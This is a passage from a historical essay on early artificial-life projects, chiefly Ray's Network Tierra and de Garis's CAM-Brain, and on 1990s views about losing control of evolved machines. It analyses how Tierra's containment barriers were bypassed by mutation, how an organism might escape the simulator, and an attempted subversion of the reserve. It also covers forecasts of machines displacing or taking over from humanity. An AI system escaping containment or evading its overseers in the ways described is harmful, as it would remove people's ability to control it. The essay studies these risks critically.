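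The last barrier Ray promised was a hard limit on how much each organism could send, to stop mutants from "spewing to the net". If traffic was still too heavy, he would penalize organisms for using the network, so that they would evolve to use it less.

This barrier failed in practice, and a small mutation could be enough to get past it. The first version of the network ancestor checked whether a report on another computer was recent by halving the report's age several times, dropping any remainder, and accepting the report if the result was zero. With five halvings, any age below 32 units passes. If a mutation disables two of the halvings, only ages below 8 pass, and the organism keeps requesting newer reports. In early tests, the number of these requests grew 100 to 1,000 times. Ray's team made each request take ten processor steps instead of one, which reduced the problem but didn't end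 it, and in 1997 the team removed the request instruction.

By then the experiment had already caused the complaint about congestion that drove it back inside ATR. The organisms had never left the participating computers, but their messages travelled over the real network and so could inconvenience people outside the reserve.

Ray also wrote that the organisms would have no way to sense real machines or the real network. This was not quite true, because the experiment depended on their sensing how much processor time each computer's owner left free, although they could not use that information to escape.

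### The comparison with e-mail

When people worried about wild organisms on the internet, Ray replied that mail programs already carry messages from human beings, who are wilder because they are "beyond control, and sometimes actually malicious". The messages do no damage in transit because the mail program treats them as data. Tierra would also treat its organisms as data, and Ray expected it to be as well behaved as the mail program.

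The comparison correctly shifts attention from the organisms to the program that carries them. If that program handles every possible message safely, it doesn't matter how strange the sender is. But e-mail was an unfortunate example. The 1988 worm spread partly through a flaw in sendmail, a common mail program, that let a distant computer give it commands. The worm also sent another program more data than it had room for. The excess overwrote part of the memory, and the computer ran some of it as code. In both cases, faults in the receiving program let incoming data control what the computer did.

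Tierra's simulator had faults too. It was written in C, which does not automatically check that data fit into the space set aside for them. On 27 May 1996, Ray's team started a test on four computers with mutation switched on, and it soon crashed with "segmentation violations", errors in which a program tries to use memory it is not allowed to access. The mutated organisms had used new instructions that nobody had fully tested. The team needed about two weeks to fix the faults.

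Escaping the simulator would be much harder than crashing it. An organism would have to make the simulator run some of the organism's own numbers as real machine code, and that code would then have to do something useful, such as copying itself. The worm's author knew which bytes to send, but a mutating organism would have to find them by chance, and natural selection would help only if the intermediate steps also led to more copies of the organism. Ordinary machine code is so fragile that an organism that did escape would probably stop evolving. Ray had good reason to think an accidental escape very unlikely, but not to say it was impossible.

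Ray's case also depends on every volunteer running the simulator as he wrote it. Someone who altered it could let organisms send anything anywhere, or rewrite an organism as an ordinary computer virus. The barriers were not meant to stop anyone from doing this deliberately.

### The Shimomura review

The computer maker Sun Microsystems hired an outside expert, Tsutomu Shimomura of the San Diego Supercomputer Center, to check whether the experiment was safe. Shimomura had become famous for tracking down the hacker Kevin Mitnick. He attended the first workshop on the network project, held in 1995 with money from the Santa Fe Institute. *1995 Tierra Workshop Report* (Ray, 1995) describes the discussion.

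Shimomura distinguished between what the builders want a system to do, what they think their code does, and what the code really does. The last needs testing, because proving that a system behaves as intended is sometimes very difficult.

The workshop participants spent little time on outsiders' most common fear, that the organisms would run wild on the internet. Ray calls this the "Terminator 2 / Jurassic Park scenario" and reports that nobody present thought it realistic, because the virtual machines confined the organisms securely.

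Shimomura was more concerned about people who might take over the reserve. Network Tierra would be a very large general-purpose computer, perhaps the largest in the world, and someone might want to use it for a big calculation such as breaking a code. Shimomura imagined a hacker designing an organism that did the calculation and reproduced better than the wild ones. Once released, it would spread through the reserve and might evolve to calculate faster.

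Ray objected that domesticated organisms do not survive in the wild. He said that bananas planted in a rain forest just die, and that an organism with an extra job to do would lose to one without it. Even a small handicap would be enough. Suppose that a wild organism copies itself in 1,000 steps and the hacker's takes 1,100. In the time the wild one doubles 11 times, the hacker's doubles only 10 times, so its numbers halve relative to the wild one's. After the wild one has doubled 110 times, the hacker's relative numbers have fallen to about a thousandth of their starting level. A mutant of the hacker's organism that lost the extra calculation would have the same advantage over the original.

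This assumes that the two are equally good at copying themselves, and some participants thought a talented programmer could write an organism good enough to make up for the burden, at least for as long as the calculation took. Ray then pointed out an easier method, which was to set up fake hosts and flood the reserve with new copies. In the example, the hacker's organisms lose about 6 per cent of their relative numbers in each wild generation, so he would only have to keep replacing that 6 per cent. Everyone agreed that flooding could work, though it would be hard to do, and they proposed tools to detect it. A fake host could have joined easily, because Tierra later added to its list of participants any computer that sent it a message.

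The group also found a privacy problem. Each host reported its speed to the others, and this partly revealed when the host's owner was working. The problem got worse when Ray's team made Tierra sleep after every touch of the keyboard or mouse, because other hosts then recorded the sleeping host's speed as zero. The workshop participants chose to describe both risks in the documentation and let volunteers decide.

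These findings are sensible, but they came from a discussion rather than a test. Shimomura knew Tierra only in general terms. Ray had arranged a trial network for him to experiment on, with computers from institutions in Europe, the United States and Japan, but Ray (1995), in *A network experiment*, reports that Shimomura did not want to experiment on it during the workshop. The workshop therefore did not answer Shimomura's own third question, what the system really does. Ray, in *Who*, lists eight participants whose comments he used in revising the report, and Shimomura is not among them. Neither that report nor the *Second Tierra Workshop Report* (Ray, 1996) has a section presenting a review by Shimomura.

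One participant in the project, Manor Askenazi, tried an attack. Ray (1996) describes its two stages in *Manor Askenazi's efforts to subvert Tierra*. Askenazi would first release organisms that copied themselves faster than any wild ones, took over the memory and then killed themselves. Organisms carrying the application he wanted to run would then move into the empty space. The attack had not worked by June 1996, because evolution removed the suicidal behaviour before the takeover was complete.

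This supports Ray's claim that selection removes behaviour that does an organism no good, although suicide is about the easiest behaviour for selection to remove. It also suggests that writing a restraint into evolving programs is not a reliable way to make them safe, because selection will tend to remove the restraint if it reduces the number of copies they make. Ray's barriers avoided this problem because they were in the simulator, which did not evolve.

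### From wild organism to product

At an open lecture during the 1995 workshop, Ray said that the strategy for the reserve was to create the right conditions and then "get out of the way", according to his summary, *Tom & Kurt's lecture* (Ray, 1995). People would take control later, in what he called domestication.

In Ray's plan, "digital naturalists" would first explore the reserve and publish what they found about its organisms' behaviour and ecology, as Ray had done for twenty years in tropical forests. Occasionally they would notice an organism doing something useful to people. They would capture a few specimens, study them in a laboratory and breed them on a "farm" to improve the useful behaviour and reduce unruly behaviour. They might also insert code written by hand or taken from other organisms. Ray expected some organisms to resist domestication, as alligators have, though people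 still ranch alligators for their hides.

Before delivering an organism to users, its breeders would "neuter" it so that it could not reproduce. It would also run in an environment without mutation. Anyone could take wild organisms from the reserve, but companies could sell the domesticated ones.

Evolution needs both reproduction and variation, so removing either stops it. Ray proposed to remove both, so a mistake with one would not by itself set the product evolving again. In Tierra, for example, an engineer could neuter an organism by disabling any one step of its copying.

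A successful product would end up outside most of the barriers. The network-navigating programs that Ray expected, which he called network agents, would be of little use if they could reach only other Tierra installations. He also suggested translating finished code to run directly on users' machines, which would make it faster.

| Safeguard | Wild organism in the reserve | Finished network agent |
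|---|---|---|
| Runs only on the virtual machine | Yes | Not after translation |
| Reaches only participating computers | Yes | Not if it is to be useful |
| Has a limit on its traffic | Planned | Only if the seller adds one |
| Cannot reproduce | No | Yes |
| Does not mutate | No | Yes |

Ray could reply that the agent no longer needs those barriers. They are meant to contain programs that copy themselves and change, and he proposed translating code only after breeders had made it sterile. A faulty agent might then annoy its owner, like any other faulty program, but it could not multiply or evolve ways to avoid removal. This is a good answer to the fear of an epidemic, and it addresses the danger Levy described.

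Neutering stops an organism from reproducing but leaves the rest of its behaviour unchanged, so it doesn't deal with what a single agent might do. A network agent's ancestors would have competed for processor time for thousands of generations, and the breeders would have to find and remove any behaviour from that period that was unwelcome on other people's computers. Ray proposed to judge the code only by its performance, and de Garis's memory unit had already shown that such tests can miss things.

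Sterile products can also become very common. Corn, for example, depends on people to spread its seeds, and they plant it over vast areas. If an agent sold well, its maker would copy it millions of times, along with any fault that testing had missed. The maker could at least correct the fault in an update, and the old version would not evolve to resist the update.

The scheme also relies on breeders to sterilise the organisms. The wild organisms would be in the public domain, and Ray proposed no rule or authority to ensure that everyone who took one sterilised it. Someone could translate a fertile organism into real machine code and release it. It would probably evolve very little, for the same reason as an accidental escapee, but a program can do damage without evolving, as the worm had.

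### Whether machine intelligence would come at all

Thomas Ray disagreed with de Garis and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who both treated the arrival of superhuman machines as close to inevitable. He gave his reasons in an essay on Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). The essay appeared in 2002 in the collection *Are We Spiritual Machines?*.

In *Kurzweil's Turing Fallacy*, Ray objected most to the idea of making an intelligent machine by copying a human brain into a computer. He named the fallacy after Turing's test, in which a machine counts as intelligent if people conversing with it by text cannot tell it from a human. Ray thought this test had misled people into expecting artificial minds to resemble their own.

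Kurzweil had suggested scanning a brain and reproducing it connection by connection, without fully understanding it. Ray replied that the brain is a chemical organ. Some of its signals cross a single junction between two cells, while others spread through the tissue or travel in the blood. Ray argued that a metal copy with the same shape would behave nothing like a brain. To reproduce the brain's behaviour, engineers would have to work out what each part contributes and find an electronic process that does the same job, which would require the understanding Kurzweil hoped to do without.

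This is a good objection to blind copying. Ray went further and called it "impossible" to copy a brain in the materials of a computer, but he showed only that one way of doing so, finding an electronic equivalent for each function, would be extremely hard.

He also separated three things that he thought people confused: a machine with as much computing power as a brain, a machine that performs as well as a human mind, and a machine that thinks like a human mind. He accepted that computers would someday match the brain's computing power. He considered matching the mind's performance a software problem, and software does not improve automatically as chips do. The largest programs already had tens of millions of lines, and he doubted that people could manage programs ten or a hundred times longer. He saw no evidence that anyone would ever design intelligent software. His argument applies to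 programs that people write line by line, but it is much weaker against programs that learn from examples, which the essay does not consider.

Ray's alternative was to use evolution, which doesn't depend on preconceptions about what a mind should be like. In this essay he retold his story of the robots and the flask of chemicals, this time to show the limits of design. Robot engineers who had never seen living things might design tiny molecular switches, but they would never think of neurons. He argued that people know as little about what kind of intelligence suits a computer, so he proposed letting it evolve in the reserve. But he knew that digital evolution had produced little so far, and he described himself as "ambivalent" about whether artificial intelligence would emerge.

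If it did emerge from the reserve, he expected it to be "fundamentally alien" and to complement human abilities instead of duplicating them. The essay gives reasons for expecting it to be alien but hardly any for expecting it to complement people, and it does not discuss whether such a mind might be dangerous. Being different does not prevent conflict; Tierra's parasites, for example, differed from their hosts and lived at their expense. The organisms in the reserve would not compete with people for processor time as long as the simulator gave them only what people left unused.

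## Other early views: shape artificial life, or accept losing control

De Garis expected people to lose control of evolved minds and go to war over them, while Ray expected to keep evolving programs confined. Several of their contemporaries also believed machines would evolve, but held different views on how much control people needed and whether losing it would be a disaster.

### Farmer and Belin: steer it from the start

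J. Doyne Farmer, one of the physicists who had advised Ray at Los Alamos, and the lawyer Alletta Belin wrote *Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution* for a symposium in honour of the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. Gell-Mann had asked the speakers where their work would lead in fifty to a hundred years. Farmer and Belin (1990) answered that a new class of organisms, such as robots, self-copying programs and genetically engineered creatures, would probably appear in that time. They wrote in their abstract that these could become "either the ugliest terrestrial disaster, or the most beautiful creation of humanity".

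They thought the economic incentives were too strong for anyone to prevent this. One of their examples was a NASA study of machines that would mine aluminium on the Moon and build copies of themselves. The study group concluded that 100 metric tons of equipment would be enough to start. If every machine built one copy a year, one machine would become 1,024 in ten years, and the owner would have paid to transport only the first.

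Farmer and Belin based their dates on a rough estimate of the brain's computing power. They assumed ten billion neurons, each switching at 100 bits a second, for a total of 10¹² bits a second, and expected computers to reach that level by about 2025. De Garis later put the figure at 10¹⁶ because he counted the connections between neurons. Farmer and Belin assumed that computing power grows a thousandfold every twenty years, so using his higher figure would delay their date by only about 27 years. They were less certain about software. If a few conceptual breakthroughs were enough to make it robust, they expected artificial life to emerge fully by the middle of the twenty-first century.

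Farmer and Belin also expected artificial life to evolve very fast, because conscious choice would partly replace random mutation. A giraffe that stretches its neck does not pass a longer neck on to its calves, although the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck thought it did. Human culture works roughly as Lamarck described, because people teach their children what they have learned, and it changes far faster than human bodies. They imagined a giraffe that decides its offspring would benefit from longer necks and rewrites their genes. If only one possible change in a thousand helps, blind mutation needs about a thousand attempts, on average, to find it, while a designer who understands the genes may need only one.

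The "conscious control" that Farmer and Belin described would not necessarily stay with people. At first people would modify the organisms for commercial purposes, much as they redesign cars. Later the organisms might redesign themselves, as "self-modifying, autonomous tools". This resembles de Garis's 1990 argument, except that his artilect tries random changes, while their organism understands what it is changing. Such an organism would make fewer accidental changes to its goals but would be better at pursuing goals that people disliked.

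Farmer and Belin worried particularly about war. They retold the plot of Stanisław Lem's novel *Fiasco*, in which two sides on a distant planet put weapons into orbit. Each side learns to jam the other's signals, so both give their satellites more autonomy. Carrying material into space is difficult, so they also make the satellites self-reproducing. The satellites evolve into a ring of hostile organisms that nobody on the planet can control. Farmer and Belin found this "all too believable". Every step in the story solves a practical military problem, which makes it a better warning than one in which machines simply rebel.

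They therefore hoped that governments would agree on treaties to suppress military uses before anyone built such weapons. Nuclear weapons are extremely difficult to get rid of, even though they can't copy themselves. Self-reproducing war machines might be "literally out of our control" even if everybody agreed to dismantle them. Farmer and Belin also wanted people to put the technology to productive uses, and thought that studying artificial life would help people guide it. They favoured containing experiments, and gave the example of VENUS, a system in which Steen Rasmussen and colleagues let programs mutate and compete inside a specialised simulated environment. Farmer and Belin wrote that all responsible researchers followed such a protocol.

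These steps are modest for a development that Farmer and Belin thought could have more impact than nuclear weapons. They proposed no inspections or penalties and did not say how a treaty could distinguish a battlefield robot from a mining robot with similar abilities. Containment by responsible researchers also does nothing about irresponsible ones, and they themselves thought that someone would probably create a computer virus able to evolve. Their point about timing is stronger, because governments can ban a weapon more easily before their armies depend on it and may be unable to recall one that reproduces faster than people can destroy it.

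Farmer and Belin did not oppose artificial life as such. They argued that no species has lasted forever, and that humanity may be the first to create its own successor. The successors might be cold and malevolent if people did this badly, or far wiser than people if they did it well. People would choose the organisms' form and "innate drives", at least at the beginning. Farmer and Belin thought that rejecting artificial life without deeper consideration showed "a shallow anthropocentrism". Their point about extinction adds little to this case, because the fact that other species have died out gives humanity no reason to hurry its own replacement.

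### Hillis's sorting networks

Danny Hillis, who designed the Connection Machine, a computer with 65,536 processors working at once, doubted that ordinary engineering would ever produce a mind. Engineers divide a machine into parts, give each part to a team and agree beforehand on how the parts will connect. In *Close to the Singularity*, a chapter of the 1995 book *The Third Culture*, Hillis guessed that building a thinking machine this way would take three hundred years. He thought the parts of a brain interact too much to be separated like this. The same objection applies to de Garis's plan, in which people decided what each module would do and left only its internal design to evolution.

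Hillis's best evidence for evolution was a set of experiments in which he evolved sorting networks. *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990) describes the experiments. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of steps, each of which compares the numbers in two places and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Three numbers can be sorted in three steps, by comparing the first and second places, then the second and third, then the first and second again. The list 3, 2, 1 becomes 2, 3, 1, then 2, 1, 3, and finally 1, 2, 3.

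A network that sorts every list of zeros and ones will sort any list. There are only eight such lists of three numbers, so eight tests can prove that a three-number network is correct. If the last step is missing, the network still passes seven of the eight tests and fails only on 1, 1, 0.

Hillis worked on networks for 16 numbers, where researchers had been trying since 1962 to reduce the number of steps.

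| Network for 16 numbers | Steps |
|---|---|
| Best human design in 1962 | 65 |
| Best human design in 1964 | 63 |
| Best human designs in 1969 | 62, then 60 |
| Hillis's best result with ordinary tests | 65 |
| Hillis's best result with evolving tests | 61 |

He ran a population of 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations. Each network sorted a random sample of lists, and the better half of the population bred. Progress usually stopped after a few hundred generations, and by then nearly every network could sort most of the lists.

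Hillis then put the tests into groups of 10 to 20 lists, which he called "parasites", and let these groups evolve against the networks. When networks with a certain fault became common, parasites that exposed the fault spread, and those networks lost their advantage. In the three-number example, lists reading 1, 1, 0 would soon become common. Runs with parasites continued for tens of thousands of generations without getting stuck.

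The resulting network was only one step longer than the best human design, but Hillis had given evolution a good start by building into every network the 32 steps that begin most of the best-known designs. If the final network kept them all, evolution found only the other 29. In 1995 he described programs that began as random instructions and ended up more efficient than any he could have written by hand. He may have been referring to other experiments, but either way, beating his own hand-written programs is an easier test than beating the best known design.

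### Trusting a program that nobody understands

Hillis could not explain how his evolved sorting program worked. He trusted it partly because he could test it and partly because it descended from hundreds of thousands of programs that had survived by sorting well. He imagined someone objecting to an evolved program flying an aeroplane, and answered that passengers already trust a human pilot, whom evolution also produced and nobody fully understands. He had less confidence in the aeroplane, which engineers had designed, than in the pilot.

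A sorting network can be tested completely, so the argument from ancestry is unnecessary. There are only 65,536 possible lists of sixteen zeros and ones, and a computer can try them all. These tests can establish that the network is correct even if nobody knows why it works. A flight program cannot be checked with such a short list of tests, so trust in it would have to depend much more on its ancestry, which shows only that its ancestors coped with the conditions they met.

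The comparison with a pilot leaves out most of the reasons for trusting pilots. They train for years, pass examinations, can explain what they are doing, and usually die if the plane crashes. At first, the only reason to trust an evolved program would be its test results.

Hillis had a better answer, which was to evolve flight software while small parasitic programs tried to make it crash. He said he would rather fly with the surviving software than with software he had written himself. Adversarial tests do find faults that random tests miss. But the parasites would work inside a simulator, and if the simulator left out ice on the wings, they could not test the flight software against it.

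In an interview recorded in October 2016, Web of Stories' *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, Hillis said that he could see every line of his evolved programs but still could not explain why they sorted numbers. He compared them to a small roundworm with a few hundred nerve cells. Biologists know how all these cells connect but cannot explain how the worm's nervous system works. He concluded that people might evolve an artificial intelligence without understanding it. In 1995 he had called the approaching change "both frightening and exciting" and thought people were haughty to consider themselves the end product of evolution.

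### Kelly: control as the price

Kevin Kelly developed ideas like these into a general argument in *Out of Control* (1994). He began with the size of software. The program that routed long-distance telephone calls in the United States had about 2 million lines, and three faulty lines caused a series of failures in the summer of 1990. Microsoft's new operating system had 4 million lines. Kelly expected programs of billions of lines, which no team could test thoroughly or maintain by hand. He argued that evolution could build such programs, remove their faults and keep adapting them.

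In exchange, people would give up some of their control in several ways, according to Kelly. They would not understand an evolved flight program. They could not repair an evolved telephone network, which would have to heal itself, and they could not tell organisms like Ray's what to work on next. These losses do not mean people would be unable to switch a system off, but switching off a telephone network would be disruptive once everyone relied on it.

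Kelly also expected engineers to give up exactness. David Ackley, a computer scientist he interviewed, thought that people would stop asking whether a very large system was correct and would judge it by how well it dealt with the unexpected. This is reasonable for a telephone network, which can lose a few calls and still be useful, but it is a poor standard for flight software, which has to meet some definite requirements, such as keeping the plane from stalling close to the ground, however well it handles surprises. Kelly nevertheless predicted that evolved flight software would work flawlessly.

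The book includes a serious objection to its own argument. A student asked the biologist Stuart Kauffman how to make sure that evolution doesn't produce things nobody wants, and Kauffman replied that you can't. People can write a score for what they want, but a list of everything they don't want would be too long and would omit dangers they hadn't thought of. Kelly accepted this as part of a "devil's bargain" and doubted that people would resist the temptation. He gave less attention to the possibility of refusing it only where mistakes would be worst. Ralph Merkle, who worked on molecule-sized machines that could copy themselves, told him that international law should keep such machines from evolving at all.

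### Moravec: machines as heirs

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected people to lose both control and their place in the world, and he did not mind. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described a future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He called this future "postbiological" and denied that it would be oblivion.

Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, based his forecast on a loose parallel with the evolution of animals. He compared industrial machines without computers to single-celled organisms, and the best computer-controlled robots to simple invertebrates. He expected computer power to double every year during the 1990s, twice as fast as Farmer and Belin had assumed. The resulting thousandfold increase would allow robots to sense and move like reptiles. Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, expected robots to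 learn like mammals within the following half century.

In his later book *Robot*, Moravec argued that robots in a completely free market would displace people by outbidding them, without needing to attack anyone. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quotes the passage, which begins with a comparison to South America, where most of the mammals were once marsupials. When a land bridge to North America formed, slightly more efficient northern species displaced nearly all the marsupials within a few thousand years.

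If a hectare of land can grow food worth $2,000 a year or hold a robot factory that earns $200,000, the factory's owner can pay far more for the land than any farmer can. If factories outbid farmers everywhere, food becomes scarce and expensive, while people earn less because robots do their work more cheaply.

Moravec thought governments could delay this outcome by taxing robot industries, which might support people in comfort "perhaps for a long while", and he wanted laws requiring those industries to cooperate. In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, an undated conversation with Dike Blair, he saw "no alternative but retirement" for humanity and said the trick was to handle it gracefully.

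Moravec welcomed the robots because he regarded them as family. A publisher's synopsis of *Robot* on the bookseller Blackwell's website quotes him calling intelligent machines "children of our minds", which would learn human skills and share human goals and values. According to the synopsis, people will want these children to surpass them, and many will join them by transferring their own minds to computers.

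The market Moravec described would make it hard for the children to keep those values. Suppose two robot companies start at the same size. One spends part of its income on looking after people and grows by 9 per cent a year, while the other spends nothing on them and grows by 10 per cent. After a century the second is about two and a half times as large as the first. Taxes and laws could remove its advantage only while somebody can still enforce them against companies much cleverer than the government. Moravec's comparison with a family is also too weak for his argument, because parents who want their children to do better than they did don't usually expect to starve as a result.

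### Joy: give some research up

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, called Moravec's account a "textbook dystopia". He doubted that a human mind moved into a machine would still be human, and he wrote that robots "would in no sense be our children". He took his worries to his friend Hillis, who replied that people would merge with machines gradually and get used to it, which may be true but doesn't rule out a serious loss.

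Joy mainly feared self-replication, because a machine that copies itself, unlike a bomb that explodes once, can multiply until nobody can stop it. He was thinking of robots, genetically engineered organisms and nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules), and he expected that small groups could misuse them without rare materials or large factories. Self-copying programs on a computer network worried him much less, since at worst they disabled computers or the network. His argument was therefore not a strong objection to Ray's reserve, unless the reserve produced something that could act in the physical world.

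He rejected two ways of living with the danger. A defensive shield of tiny machines might attack the living world by mistake, and an escape into space would leave most people behind. He thought the only realistic choice was to give up the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

Joy's precedent was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. International conventions in 1972 and 1993 then banned biological and chemical weapons. He wanted similar inspections for the new technologies, though on a far larger scale, and admitted that companies would resist opening their laboratories. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it, even at great personal sacrifice.

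The precedent shows that a powerful country can give up a dangerous technology, so Farmer and Belin were too quick to treat economic or political pressure as irresistible. But such agreements are hard to enforce. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme. Robots would be even harder to control, because companies can make a lot of money from them, as Joy acknowledged.

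An inspector would also have to know which research to stop. Joy wrote that verification gets more difficult as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from permitted work. Evolutionary methods raise this problem because the same procedure that shortens a sorting network could also evolve a controller for a weapon. Joy did not say where in robotics he would draw the line. A ban on machines that build copies of themselves outside a laboratory would be easier to define than a ban on a kind of knowledge, and it would cover much of what he feared.

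### The positions compared

| Author | What would evolve | Who selects | Can control last? | What should people do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Garis | Artificial brains that later change themselves | Engineers, then perhaps survival | Nobody can guarantee it | Debate early whether to build artilects |
| Ray | Self-copying programs | Natural selection, then human breeders | Yes, with containment and sterile products | Let programs evolve in a reserve and domesticate the useful ones |
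| Farmer and Belin | Robots, programs and engineered organisms | People, then perhaps the organisms | Perhaps not, especially over war machines | Agree on treaties early and favour productive uses |
| Hillis | Programs, and eventually a thinking machine | A written score, with tests that also evolve | People can test the result without understanding it | Use evolution and test the results hard |
| Kelly | Very large software systems | Engineers and evolving opponents | Only in part | Accept less control in return for abler systems |
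| Moravec | Robots and the companies that run them | Buyers and competition | For a time, through taxes and laws | Retire gracefully and welcome the heirs |
| Joy | Self-copying robots, organisms and tiny machines | He says little about selection | Perhaps not once copying runs wild | Give up the most dangerous research and inspect laboratories |

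## How scientists, critics and the press responded

Journalists usually presented de Garis as a man who was building a brain and feared that brains like it would cause a war. People who looked more closely tended to judge the machine and the prediction separately. Some admired the machine but did not believe the war would come, while others doubted that the machine would ever amount to a brain. Ray got friendlier coverage, and the main worry about his work was that self-copying programs would run on other people's computers.

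### The press and the brain builder

In 1997 WIRED magazine published Kristi Coale's "The Architect of Man's Demise" (28 August) and Roderick Simpson's "The Brain Builder" (December), both about de Garis. On the day Coale's article appeared, Hal Finney's *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (1997) summarised a WIRED interview with de Garis for the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped to overcome human limits through technology. In this version of the war, the Cosmists flee into space to build their artilects and the Terrans chase them. By 2008 de Garis had changed the scenario so that the first attack takes place on Earth.

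The BBC ran a report headed "Best brain boosts artificial life" on 7 January 1999, before Genobyte had finished the machine. Eight days later, Jon Bashor's *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware* (1999) described de Garis's visit to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. De Garis admitted that his laboratory was "a bit fringey" but expected people to start taking the work seriously. He would count the robot kitten a success if it could amuse an average person for half an hour.

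He also told Bashor that he planned to spend 1999 designing the brain's architecture, beginning with one module and working up to 32,000. His group considered this its biggest challenge. In a column for Times Higher Education, de Garis then gave the same job to his new group at Starlab for 2000. In 2001 the group was still checking whether single modules evolved well enough. Anyone who compared the two announcements could have seen that the plan was slipping, but most readers would have seen only one.

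De Garis did much to encourage the more sensational coverage. In the spring of 2000 he spent three weeks filming with the Discovery Channel, including at a First World War cemetery at Ypres, for a ten-minute piece that he expected to reach several hundred million people. Bryan Moss, who saw it on television that June, told the Extropians that it showed the atomic bomb, human skulls and a ruined world, with de Garis looking serious beside his machine. Moss found the comparison of intelligence with explosives disturbing. He jokingly blamed Bill Joy, whose warning about self-replicating technology had appeared that year.

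### Doubts about the machine

Sean McLennan assessed the project more carefully in *Building Artificial Brains* (1999), a paper he wrote for "AI Hope and Hype", a course taught by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. He called the CAM-Brain Machine a "monumental achievement" and thought it would be valuable even if the kitten failed, because engineers could use it to evolve small networks for ordinary devices.

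McLennan's main objection concerned the connections between modules. De Garis's group believed that a single module of about 1,000 neurons was too complex for people to design, yet it expected people to design a brain out of 32,000 of them. McLennan thought this contradicted the whole reason for using evolution, and found it odd that nobody seemed to have considered evolving the connections too. De Garis had hoped to do this in 1996, but it would have been hard. People would have had to evolve the modules and decide how to score kitten behaviour, then test each candidate whole brain on how well it controlled a kitten. If each trial lasted one minute, the 60,000 trials of a long run would take about six weeks.

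McLennan also found that the kitten's movements needed more human help than one might expect of an evolved brain. The full simulation of the kitten was too slow for evolution, so the group used a simpler model made of blocks and wrote approximate starting values into the chromosomes by hand. The block kitten learned to walk, veer left, bow, stretch, arch its back and do something like the breast stroke. The group still had to repeat the process with the full simulation and then with a real robot.

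McLennan was more hopeful than de Garis about understanding evolved circuits. De Garis accepted that nobody would understand them. McLennan replied that the engineers knew the exact structure of every module and could in principle record every signal in it, so someone might later find a way to analyse the data. He noted that scientists often learn to reproduce something before they can explain it. This is a good reply to the claim that evolved circuits must remain mysterious, but it would have been little help to an engineer who needed to know that year whether a module was safe.

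McLennan generously judged the group "not far behind" schedule, although it had promised a billion neurons and now planned for about 40 million, or 4 per cent. He also wrote that the machine could update all 32,000 modules 10 to 20 times a second, whereas Bashor had reported 300 times. Bashor's figure is for single clock ticks. Controlling a robot at McLennan's rate would take at least 500 ticks a second, but the speed given in McLennan's own list of specifications works out at no more than about 335. He had apparently mistaken the update rate the robot kitten needed for the rate the machine could achieve.

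Members of the Extropians list were less patient. In November 1996 the science fiction writer Damien Broderick (1996), in *de Garis brain project*, passed on de Garis's statement that he already had 10 million neurons and expected to reach a billion by 2001. When Broderick checked de Garis's website thirteen months later, he found the same figure of 10 million and the same claim that the project was on time. To reach a billion by 2001, the group would have had to roughly triple the number every year.

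In June 1997 another member, Eugene Leitl, forwarded an announcement from de Garis with the comment "Ah. It's him again" (*Maximizing Evolution Speed & CAM-Brain Machine*, 1997). De Garis wrote that he and Korkin were about to show a prototype, and that further machines would probably cost about $70,000 each, most likely from 1998. ATR received its first machine in May 1999, and Starlab's cost half a million dollars.

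The list's most detailed criticism came in January 2000, in a thread called *(de Garis') are fake neurons*. De Garis was by then predicting a brain of a trillion neurons by about 2011, several times as many as a person has. The title came from Leitl, who had pointed out that de Garis's artificial neurons did much less than living ones. Leitl added that size was necessary for intelligence but not sufficient. He also disputed that electronics would make the brain faster than a living one, because its neurons were patterns stored in memory and the chips could work on only a small part of that memory at a time. He was right about the brain as a whole, because the machine ran its modules one after another, but all the cells within a module did update together.

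Ramez Naam (2000), a computer scientist, looked on de Garis's website for an explanation of how the modules would fit together. He found almost nothing except that people would define the architecture, and wrote that it was hard to share de Garis's confidence without knowing how he planned to do it. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000), who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence, wrote that de Garis would "just wind up with a big honkin' earthworm" unless he had a source of richness equal to the human brain's. Yudkowsky explained that the brain has hundreds of regions with different local structures, a complicated plan for how they communicate, and ways of learning that draw more structure from the world.

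This criticism has held up well. McLennan, Naam and Yudkowsky all saw that the hard part was organising the modules, and the project never solved that problem. The project also ran out of money early, so nobody knows how far a longer effort would have got.

Ben Goertzel, who later worked with de Garis in China, was more enthusiastic. His profile of de Garis called the machine "a huge boon to AI research" and a reproach to a field with too little imagination. He still saw a limit in how candidates were scored. People had to specify which outputs should follow from which inputs, but someone learning to deal with other people rarely has one exactly correct response to aim at. De Garis told him that real artificial intelligence was "still many decades away", because nobody knew how the brain stored a memory or what an idea was. That was much more modest than his forecasts of a trillion neurons,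 but the two views were compatible because he did not think size alone would produce a mind.

### Doubts about the war

Most critics of the war forecast said less about why they thought it was wrong. An old version of de Garis's encyclopedia entry, copied on the website Knowledge (XXG), quotes the artificial intelligence researcher Chris Malcolm, who called the scenario "entertaining science fiction horror stories" that had caught the media's attention. This may describe the coverage fairly, but it gives no reason to think the war unlikely. The entry also lists Kevin Warwick as a critic because he called the scenario a "hellish nightmare". Warwick had warned that machines might take over and had argued the Terran side against de Garis in Zurich, so he may have meant that the outcome would be terrible rather than absurd.

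Finney compared the forecast with Moravec's suggestion that intelligent machines would go into space and leave Earth alone for a time. De Garis instead expected the Terrans to pursue the Cosmists into space and try to destroy them. Finney concluded that de Garis had "a ways to go before his machines take over". This was true, since his machine had only a few evolved modules. But de Garis had placed the war late in the twenty-first century, so the weakness of his hardware in 1997 is little evidence against his forecast.

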